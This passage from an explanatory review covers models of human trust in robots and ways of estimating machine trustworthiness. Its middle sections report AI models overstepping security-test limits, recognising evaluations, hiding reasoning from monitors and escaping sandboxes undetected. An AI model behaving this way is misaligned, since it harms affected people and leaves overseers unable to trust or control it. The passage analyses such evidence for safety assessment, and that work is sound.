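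OPTIMo did better than the older rule when the robot's own failures were the only measure of its performance available to both. When Xu fitted the older rule to everyone's data and added an outside measure of performance, which a working robot would rarely have, the rule did better than the three-second version of OPTIMo. Fitting the rule to one person at a time probably worked badly because each person gave only five ratings.

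OPTIMo also had more evidence about the supervisor, including the button presses, and the presses may account for much of its success. A running total of each person's presses correlated significantly with the trust ratings for 38% of participants, compared with 33% for OPTIMo's predictions. Unlike OPTIMo, the running total cannot give a level of trust between 0 and 1, but it followed the rises and falls in trust about as well.

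Interventions were also useful evidence of a person's trust. Across the sessions, trust ratings were strongly related to how much of the time a person intervened, but only weakly to how often the robot's software failed. People notice mistakes that the software misses, and they can forgive a failure that does no harm.

The meaning of an intervention depends on the task, however. Wang and colleagues combined OPTIMo with Lee and Moray's approach to model a person supervising several robots. In their system, a person can take over route planning to guide a robot through a narrow gap between obstacles, and is more likely to do so for a robot they trust. In their model, taking manual control is therefore evidence of trust, whereas in Xu's it is evidence of distrust. Anyone who applies such a model to a new task has to refit the relationship between interventions and trust.

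### The Beta model

In OPTIMo's prediction step, as in Lee and Moray's rule, a failure has the same effect however much experience the person has. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) wanted a rule that fitted three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as people gain experience with the same machine.

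Their model keeps two running counts, one for good experience and one for bad. They set the shape of a Beta distribution, a standard way to spread probability over the values between 0 and 1. The predicted trust is its average:

trust = good count ÷ (good count + bad count)

Every success adds a fixed amount to the good count, and every failure adds a fixed amount to the bad count. These two amounts and the two starting counts differ from person to person. Suppose the driver starts with a good count of 6 and a bad count of 4, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 3.

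| Event | Good count | Bad count | Trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | |
| Success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| Success | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| Failure | 8 | 7 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Success | 9 | 7 | 0.56 | +0.03 |
| Twenty more successes | 29 | 7 | 0.81 | +0.24 |
| Failure | 29 | 10 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

The first failure lowers trust by 0.13, more than the two successes before it had raised it. Researchers call this negativity bias. The heavier weight on failures accounts for only part of it. If a failure added only 1, trust would still have dropped by 0.05 at that point, while another success would have raised it by less than 0.03, because a failure is more surprising than a success to someone who expects success.

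When trust is low, a success can change it more than a failure does, even though the failure still has three times the weight. With counts of 2 and 8, for example, trust is 0.20. A success would raise it by 0.07, and a failure would lower it by 0.05.

The table also shows that trust changes less as the driver gains experience. The first and last failures each add 3 to the bad count, but the first lowers trust by 0.13 and the last by only 0.06, because the driver has much more experience by then. The same failure can therefore lower equal trust scores by different amounts. Good and bad counts of 6 and 4 give a score of 0.60, as do counts of 60 and 40, but one failure would lower the first score to 0.46 and the second only to 0.58.

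Guo and Yang also work out where trust ends up. If a machine succeeds with probability r, then after a very large number of trials:

long-run trust = r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

A driver who gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3 will end up with a trust of 0.75 in a machine that succeeds nine times in ten. If trust is meant as an expected success rate, this driver will never be well calibrated, however long the convoy runs, because trust settles at 0.90 only when successes and failures have equal weight.

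Because the Beta model uses only counts of successes and failures, the order of events doesn't affect the final score. Twenty successes followed by five failures leave the driver with the same trust as five failures followed by twenty successes, although after the first sequence most people would suspect that the machine had just broken. The model would also be slow to reflect that suspicion. After the twenty successes in the table, it would take eight failures in a row to bring trust below 0.50, while one would have been enough at the start. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability stays constant.

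### Testing the Beta model

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which 39 people, aged 24 on average, worked with four simulated drones. Each participant steered the drones with a joystick and checked their camera images for threats. Participants could see the display for only one task at a time, so it helped to know when they could rely on the drones' automatic threat alerts. The alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one. They received $10 and a bonus of up to $5 for doing well.

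To predict each participant's trust, Guo and Yang first estimated the typical range of starting counts and weights from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these to fit the participant's own ratings from the first ten trials, and again after every tenth trial. Most participants started with a favourable view of the drones and gave failures more weight than successes.

The Beta model's average error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Both differences were statistically significant. Guo and Yang attribute them mainly to the fact that trust settles over time, which a linear rule cannot reproduce.

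The comparison disadvantaged OPTIMo more than it did Lee and Moray's model. Guo and Yang altered both models to use only the drones' performance history, which removed the supervisor's interventions from OPTIMo. Xu had found that these interventions were much more closely related to trust than software failures were. The result is good evidence that the Beta rule describes the effect of successes and failures better than a linear rule does, but it doesn't show whether the Beta model would outperform the complete OPTIMo in a task where people can intervene.

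The Beta model also relied on people's own trust ratings. Its error was 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Most people's trust changed little in the later trials, so repeating each person's last rating might also have predicted it well. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with this method, so it is hard to tell how much the model improves predictions between ratings.

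The model is also limited to two outcomes, success or failure, whereas a delivery robot may arrive safely but ten minutes late. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) replaces the two outcomes with a continuous score and updates trust at every step of a task. The scoring rule comes from an optimisation method, so a designer doesn't have to write one by hand.

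### Differences between people

Guo and Yang's model predicted some people much better than others. They sorted the 39 participants by two measures, the size of the model's error and the person's average trust (on a logarithmic scale), and found three groups:

- Rational decision makers, whom Guo and Yang call Bayesian, changed their trust much as the model predicts.
- Oscillators moved up and down sharply throughout, so the model fitted them badly.
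- Disbelievers kept their trust very low whatever the drones did.

"Rational" here means only that a person's trust follows the model. Someone who gives failures three times the weight of successes can be in the rational group and still trust a good machine too little.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, looked for the same groups in 45 new people. Each participant guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses and chose whether to go straight in or send an armoured robot first, which was safer but took about ten seconds. A drone recommended one of the two options, based partly on its estimate of the participant's trust. The researchers counted its advice as a success if following it gave a better immediate result than doing the opposite. The Beta model's error was 0.127, compared with 0.072 in the earlier study,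 though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

The same three groups appeared. Disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two groups and were less extroverted than the oscillators. Oscillators were more frustrated by the task than rational decision makers. Bhat and colleagues hope such traits could help identify a person's group. But they sorted people by nearly the same two measures as Guo and Yang, so the similarity of the groups is not surprising. Anyone the model fits badly will end up among the oscillators, whether their trust really swings or they just move the rating slider carelessly.

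However many groups there are, a model of the average person will mispredict many individuals' trust. In the Beta model, a disbeliever might start with counts of 1 for success and 99 for failure. Ten successes, each adding 1 to the success count, would raise their trust only from 0.01 to 0.10. The same ten successes would raise the trust of someone who starts with 6 and 4 from 0.60 to 0.80. A machine would therefore gain little of the disbeliever's trust from a few easy successes.

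Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this problem but needs many ratings per person. As a compromise, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) fitted one model to each group of similar people in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they did subtraction problems in between. When their trust changed, they pressed a button to raise or lower their reported trust by five percentage points.

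Williams and colleagues went back to a linear rule but let it switch between two sets of weights. One set applies when the robots have recently been finding survivors more slowly than expected, given their record so far, and the other applies when they have been doing at least as well as expected. Within each set:

next trust = A × trust now + B × performance relative to expectation + constant

Further adjustments keep the result between 0% and 100%. With two sets of weights, trust can fall faster than it rises, or the other way round.

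The researchers fitted the rule to each person's first session and then grouped people by their two values of A. They called 59% of participants ambivalent, 33% pessimistic (trust is quick to lose and slow to gain) and 8%, or about four people, optimistic (quick to gain and slow to lose). The ambivalent group also showed negativity bias, since a shortfall in performance moved their trust about 2.7 times as much as an equally large improvement.

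The labels depend only on A, so they should be read with some caution. In the pessimistic group, B is negative, so the rule predicts that trust falls as performance improves within either set of conditions. Few people can really respond like that. The weights may be making up for something the model leaves out, or there may have been too little data to estimate them well.

When used to predict trust in a second session, the group models had smaller maximum errors than a single model for everyone. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the maximum errors were also smaller than those of the individual models, which had probably overfitted each person's first session. However, if each group's model was scored only on its own members, this comparison favours small groups, because the largest error among four people tends to be smaller than the largest among 51, even if the models are equally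 good. A machine would also have to identify a new person's group before using a group model.

### Trust that carries over between tasks

All the models so far use a single level of trust for the whole machine. That suits a drone with one job, but a household robot may carry cups well and still get lost in the hallway. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied how much a person's experience with a robot on one task affects their trust in it on another.

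Thirty-two people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each of two machines to do three tasks. One machine was a real household robot that could pick up objects or find its way around a room, and the other was a simulated self-driving car that could park or deal with junctions and roundabouts. People then watched each machine either succeed at two other tasks or fail at both, and rated their trust in it on the first three tasks again.

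Trust carried over mostly between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in a task of the same kind differed from their trust in the task they had just watched by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for the other kind of task. The demonstrations also changed trust in the other kind of task, but by less.

Task difficulty also affected how trust carried over. People who saw the car succeed at a hard task readily trusted it with an easier one, but success at an easy task did less to raise their trust in it for a harder one. The average gap in trust between the two tasks was 1.25 points in the first case and 2.43 in the second. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but this effect was not statistically significant.

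These results also show that a general trust questionnaire is less useful for predicting trust in unfamiliar kinds of task. Scores on Muir's questionnaire, which asks about the machine as a whole, correlated at 0.93 or more with trust in tasks very similar to the ones people had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in a different kind of task.

Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function, with a value for every task. They turn the words of each task's description into a list of numbers and place the task on a map where similar tasks lie close together. In one version of the model, a success raises trust at that point on the map and, to a lesser degree, at the points around it. The share that carries over is:

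similarity = exp(−distance²)

A task at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.78, so it receives 78% of the effect of a first success. A task at a distance of 2 receives about 2%. These effects apply to an underlying score, which the model converts into a trust level between 0 and 1. To allow for difficulty, the model starts with some imaginary past successes and failures and learns their place on the map from the data.

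This version updates trust by the rules of probability, as in the drowsy driver example earlier. A second version uses a neural network that learns how to update trust, and a hybrid adds a learned correction to the probability rules. Soh and colleagues tested all three, first on people and then on tasks left out of the training data. They compared the three versions with a linear model like OPTIMo's prediction step and with a model in which trust never changes. The table shows the average gap between predicted and reported trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

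| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Probability rules | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| One level of trust, linear | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

Modelling trust in each task separately helped most with new tasks, where a robot would need it. With new people and household tasks, the gain over a single level of trust was small. The hybrid's success suggests that people update their trust roughly rationally, but with regular departures that a network can learn. As in Guo and Yang's study, participants only watched, so the linear model had no data on interventions. They also saw just two demonstrations from each machine, and their answers had no consequences,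 so the study provides little evidence of how trust spreads between tasks over months of use.

Verbal descriptions of tasks are a weak basis for judging how similar the tasks are. After the robot avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one of the models predicted sensible trust values of 0.86 for going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana. But it also predicted a trust of 0.83 that the robot could "navigate to the moon", because the wording resembles that of the other navigation tasks. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues instead describe a task by the capabilities it requires, and later compared that approach with OPTIMo and Soh's model.

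## Judging how much trust a machine deserves

Judging whether trust is calibrated requires an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness that doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. In the Beta model, for example, a driver can end up with a trust of 0.75 in a follower that succeeds nine times in ten. Only someone who knows the follower's success rate can tell that the driver is too wary.

### Counting failures

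The simplest way to get one is to run the machine many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with the same unknown probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives is the 95% upper bound, which solves:

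(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. Such a record cannot exclude a failure rate of 1%, because about one in 20 machines with that rate would pass the same test. A machine that fails once in 200 runs would pass it 22% of the time. A single failure loosens the bound considerably:

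| Runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Showing that a machine fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. Counting failures alone is therefore least practical for rare disasters, where people most want reassurance.

After n runs without a failure, a trustor who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next run at 1 ÷ (n + 2), or 0.33% after 300 runs. That is a reasonable forecast, while the 1% bound is a cautious limit on how high the machine's failure rate could be.

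### When the count misleads

The formula assumes independent runs, but test runs often repeat the same situations. If the follower's 300 runs were ten situations repeated 30 times each, and its software responded identically to every repeat of a situation, they would amount to ten trials, and the bound would be 26%.

It also matters how many of the runs gave the machine a chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where the company's Claude language models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The scan found four. The resulting rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts means very little, because the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts. All four incidents came from tests built by the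 same partner, where a mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

A much smaller set of runs gave a very different rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This rate and the earlier one apply to particular models in particular conditions, not to Claude in general. Any machine would look safe if the count included millions of runs in which it had no opportunity to fail.

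Some failures also go unnoticed. Anthropic's initial scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident. If each run fails with probability p and a check catches a share d of failures, the chance that n runs all appear clean is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p rises to about 3 ÷ (d × n). If the check catches half the failures, 300 apparently clean runs give a bound of 2%.

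The tests must also resemble the machine's actual use. If 30 of the follower's 300 clean runs were on icy roads, the bound for those roads is 9.5%. If none were, the tests give no bound for icy roads.

Finally, the machine must stay the same. After a software update, the old record describes a different machine, and the tester has to argue that the change did not matter. Language models change especially fast. Anthropic's first two risk reports appeared six months apart. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against what its developers intend, rose from "very low" in the first report to "low" in the second.

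### Machines that can recognise a test

The follower brakes the same way on a test track as on a motorway, because nothing in its software depends on the difference. Developers of language models cannot assume that their models will behave the same way in tests as in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

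Suppose a model behaves well in 300 such runs and raises the possibility of a test in 288 of them. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, all 300 runs count and the bound is still 1%. If suspicion makes it more careful, only the other 12 runs show how it acts when it takes the situation to be real, and the bound for those conditions is 22%. A tester cannot tell from the 96% figure alone which bound applies. The model may also consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and might consider it just as often in ordinary use.

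The tester can't safely rely on the 12 runs either. The model may have had the same suspicion in some of them without writing it down, and those runs may be unusual in other ways, such as having shorter tasks.

A better approach is to vary what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. OpenAI did something like this when it told its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, that a monitor was watching. They then wrote noticeably less of their reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI findings. This shows that being watched can change what a model writes, but not how much more often it misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

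A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in real use. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A test can therefore understate or overstate the danger, and repeating the same test would repeat the error. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already identified a model's awareness of being tested as a possible weakness in Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

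### Unable or unwilling

A machine may have a clean record because it cannot do a certain kind of harm, or because it can but does not try. For any one kind of harm:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Another AISI experiment, described in the same news account, measured something close to both parts. Researchers told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried in the least protected sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there.

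If the refusal rate stayed the same, a rise from 15% to 45% would triple the number of undetected escapes, even though the model was no more willing to try. The refusal rate also doesn't show how often the model would try to escape without being asked, because the researchers had asked it to. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

We can argue that a machine is unable to cause a certain harm without knowing what it is disposed to do. If the follower's steering cannot take it out of its lane, it will not swerve into oncoming traffic, whatever software it runs. But this argument holds only while the machine remains unable to cause the harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October report for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic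 harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to make the models well-behaved. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

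Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it removed nothing. Some examples left out of the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Inability is also hard to prove. One success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may fail at a task it can do because the testers prompted it badly or because it was not trying. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several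 weeks. It based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI-run research had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by November.

Greater ability can make a machine more or less trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues treat ability as a reason to trust someone with a task, but it can also make a machine with a bad disposition more dangerous. A developer who has relied on a model's inability to do harm therefore needs better evidence about disposition with each more capable model.

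A machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its disposition. Wood gives the example of a weapon system that strikes less reliably than another because its designers built in safeguards for civilians. A tester who counts every withheld strike as a failure would rate the system with safeguards less trustworthy, so the tester first has to decide whether holding back is a failure.

### Evidence from the machine itself

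Few users have 300 test runs to look at, so they judge a machine by signals such as a confidence level, a warning light or an explanation. In *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) call such signals assurances, which they define as any property or behaviour of a machine that can raise or lower a user's trust. A soothing voice would therefore count as an assurance even if the machine didn't work. They distinguish these soft assurances from hard ones, which are structured evidence that a system meets its specification. Engineers use hard assurances for certification, but users often find them difficult to relate to.

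A soft assurance, such as "I am sure," is evidence of reliability only if the machine gives it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a machine is right 60% of the time and says "I am sure" with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The phrase is twice as likely with a right answer, so hearing it raises the chance that the answer is right from 60% to 75%. If the machine also said it with 80% of its wrong answers, hearing it would leave the chance at 60%.

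Users can rely on a machine's stated confidence only after someone has checked it against the machine's results. The check has to cover the kind of task at hand, because a self-driving car whose stated confidence matches its results on dry roads may be overconfident on ice.

Explanations are harder to check. An explanation is evidence about a decision only if it reflects how the machine reached that decision, and a machine can produce a plausible account that does not. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so monitors can read it. But models can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content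 out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. A well-behaved model would rarely write that it will switch off a monitor, but a badly behaved model may leave anything suspicious out of its reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026, *Science News*) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

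Training can weaken this evidence further. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed some of its models' reasoning to this pressure, one of several lapses that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Combining weak evidence

Developers accept that none of this evidence is enough by itself, but argue that several layers together can justify trust within limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. One is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Four arguments support this second claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial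 training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic judges that each argument alone shows such an oversight to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they show it to be "very unlikely". Further claims concern safeguards such as monitoring, sandboxes and code reviews, which Anthropic expects to prevent most catastrophes if a model is misaligned.

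This argument supports trust only in named models and only for particular kinds of harm. Within those limits, the reasoning is sound if the layers of checks fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss a danger 10% of the time would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But suppose a single cause, such as a model that recognises every test, defeats all three checks in 5% of cases. Each check could still miss 10% of the time overall, but all three would fail together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often as if they were independent.

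Awareness of testing could be such a cause, because it could make both the behavioural tests and the good record of earlier models misleading. Developers established part of that record with similar tests. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that this awareness may be more common than it believes. It also used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could affect both the behaviour and the check on it.

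Critics mostly accept the conclusion but object to the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence that the model was not capable enough. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, which included a small staff survey whose summary counted a missing answer as a "no".

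Outsiders often cannot check the argument. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

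Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing claims about whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests.

The dispute is about how often the assessment would call a dangerous model safe. Suppose it gives a "low risk" verdict to 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that a model was dangerous should still see a 6.6% chance after that verdict. If the assessment passed only 5% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to 0.6%. Developers could estimate these rates by planting known problems in models and recording how often assessors find them, although planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Outsiders can judge the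 estimates only if they can see the evidence, which is why Cotra wants transparency first.

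## Estimating whether a person can do a task

A machine that works with a person may see that person attempt a task only a few times, whereas a developer can run a machine thousands of times to see how often it fails. The convoy's follower, for example, has to base its artificial trust in the driver on the driving it has seen so far.

### Weighted scores

The simplest method scores the person on each part of the job, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the follower's software scores drivers from 0 to 1 on three skills:

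artificial trust = 0.4 × lane keeping + 0.4 × choice of speed + 0.2 × emergency braking

A driver with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets the same total, 0.76, as a driver with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. The first driver can barely make an emergency stop, but the total doesn't show this because the high lane-keeping score offsets the low braking score.

Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, built an additive trust score for a simulated rescue robot. For each of three tasks (searching rooms, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims), the robot keeps one total for whether the person can do it and another for whether they will. Both start at 0, and their sum is the artificial trust, which stays between −1 and 1. Each relevant action moves a total up or down by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. A false report of a critically injured victim's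 location lowers both totals by 0.4, while a false report about a mildly injured victim lowers both by 0.2.

The size of each step in the score depends on how important the task is and how much the teammates rely on each other to do it. The score therefore mixes evidence about the person with the consequences of failure. A false report probably reveals about as much about the person whichever victim it concerns, even though the consequences differ. This mixing makes the score hard to check, because a value of 0.4 does not predict how often the person will succeed.

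The sum also doesn't show why a score is low. Someone with 0.4 for competence and 0 for willingness gets the same total as someone with the reverse, but the first may need persuading and the second may need help. The robot's messages call a false report a lie, although a person who had misread the map would lose just as much trust. The design also has a useful separate confidence value, which rises as observations agree. The robot acts on its trust only when this value is high enough.

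To find out how people react to such a score, Centeio Jorge's team had 120 people, most with a background in computer science, work with the robot for up to ten minutes. Five of the robot's six versions showed people their score in some form. The four that also explained changes in the score increased people's trust in the robot and their satisfaction, compared with the version that showed no score. The fifth, which showed a live chart without explanations, made no significant difference to either.

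In three of the five versions, the robot's competence score for the person was also higher, at 0.80 to 0.82 compared with 0.66. People may have worked better, or they may have learned what raised the score. In one version, the robot told people that its trust had risen because they had announced which area they would search. People could then have raised their scores by announcing every search, without getting better at searching. The scores were high in every version, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond when a machine tells them it distrusts them.

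### The capability model

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues measure people and tasks on the same scale, so they don't need weights. Each task requires a certain level of a capability, from 0 to 1, and a person succeeds if their level is at least that high. The person's level is unknown, so the machine keeps an interval with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, initially 0 and 1, and treats every level in between as equally likely.

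Artificial trust is the probability that the person's capability meets the requirement *r*:

- trust = 1 if *r* is at or below *l*
- trust = (*u* − *r*) ÷ (*u* − *l*) if *r* is between *l* and *u*
- trust = 0 if *r* is at or above *u*

The middle formula gives the share of the interval that lies above the requirement.

A success at a level inside the interval raises the lower limit to that level, and a failure inside the interval lowers the upper limit to that level. Suppose the interval for a driver's vehicle control includes both 0.4 and 0.8. If the driver gets round a wet bend that requires 0.4, then fails at a difficult reversing manoeuvre that requires 0.8, the limits become 0.4 and 0.8.

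| After | Interval | Trust for a task at 0.3 | Trust for a task at 0.5 | Trust for a task at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success at 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Failure at 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A plain average of one success and one failure would be 0.5 for every task. The capability model accounts for difficulty, so the same record gives high trust for easy tasks and no trust for tasks with a difficulty of 0.8 or above.

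When a task needs several capabilities, the model multiplies the trust values for each, so a strong capability cannot make up for a missing one as it could in a weighted sum. Suppose the driver's intervals for vehicle control and night vision are both 0.4 to 0.8, and a task requires 0.5 for vehicle control and 0.6 for night vision. The trust values are then 0.75 for vehicle control and 0.5 for night vision, which gives an overall trust of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

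Multiplication assumes that the capabilities are independent. If drivers with good vehicle control also tend to have good night vision, the true probability is higher than 0.375 and could be as high as 0.5. The error can grow as designers add capabilities, since ten values of 0.9 multiply to only 0.35.

These formulas are a special case of a more general model that also covers human trustors. In the general version, the chance of success rises gradually with the person's capability *c*:

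chance of success = [1 ÷ (1 + e^(β(*r* − *c*)))]^ζ

The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success rises with capability, and ζ adjusts the shape of the curve. If β is 10 and ζ is 1, a capability 0.1 above the requirement gives a 73% chance of success, and one 0.1 below gives 27%. For the robot, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues make β so large that the curve becomes a step, so the robot is certain to succeed above the requirement and certain to fail below it.

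### Where the intervals go wrong

People sometimes fail at a task they have done before, and the update rule handles this badly. Suppose a new driver succeeds at a task that requires an ability of 0.5 and then fails at another that requires the same. The success raises the lower limit to 0.5 and the failure lowers the upper limit to 0.5, so the interval shrinks to a point. For a third task at 0.5, the first line of the formula gives a trust of 1 while the last gives 0. The formula also gives a trust of 1 for every task below 0.5 and 0 for every task above it, although two conflicting results should leave the estimate of the driver's ability uncertain.

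The rule can also leave trust at 1 for a task at a level where the person has just surprisingly failed. When someone fails below the interval, the rule extends the interval down to that level. If the interval is 0.6 to 1 and the driver fails at 0.5, it becomes 0.5 to 1. The formula still gives a trust of 1 for another task at 0.5, because the requirement equals the lower limit.

The order of events also affects the estimate, even when nothing suggests that the person has changed. For example, a person might succeed once at 0.6 and fail once at 0.5. If the success comes first, the final interval is 0.5 to 1, and trust for a task at 0.55 is 0.90. If the failure comes first, the interval is 0 to 0.6, and trust for the same task is 0.08.

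The number of observations, however, hardly matters. One success at 0.4 produces the same interval as a hundred, and either gives a trust of 1 for other tasks at 0.4. But by the 95% rule used earlier for machines, a single success cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 95%.

A further problem with failures is that the rule applies them to every capability a task needs, even though a failure shows only that at least one was too low. For example, if a new driver fails at a task that requires only 0.2 of vehicle control but 0.9 of night vision, the upper limit for vehicle control drops to 0.2. The machine's trust in the driver is then zero for any task that needs more control than that, even in daylight.

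### Fitting the interval to success rates

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues offer an alternative for machines with a longer record of the person's work. The machine groups past tasks by the level they required and calculates the share of successes at each level. It then chooses the limits that minimise the total of the squared gaps:

total over all levels of (predicted trust − share of successes)²

Suppose the driver succeeded in 10 out of 10 tasks at 0.3, 7 out of 10 at 0.5 and 2 out of 10 at 0.7. An interval of 0.38 to 0.78 fits these results exactly. At 0.5, for example, the formula gives (0.78 − 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 0.7.

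This method can handle inconsistent results, because a success and a failure at the same level give a success rate of 0.5. The order of events no longer matters. Because the method fits all the intervals jointly, it can also identify which capability is causing the failures if the tasks are varied enough.

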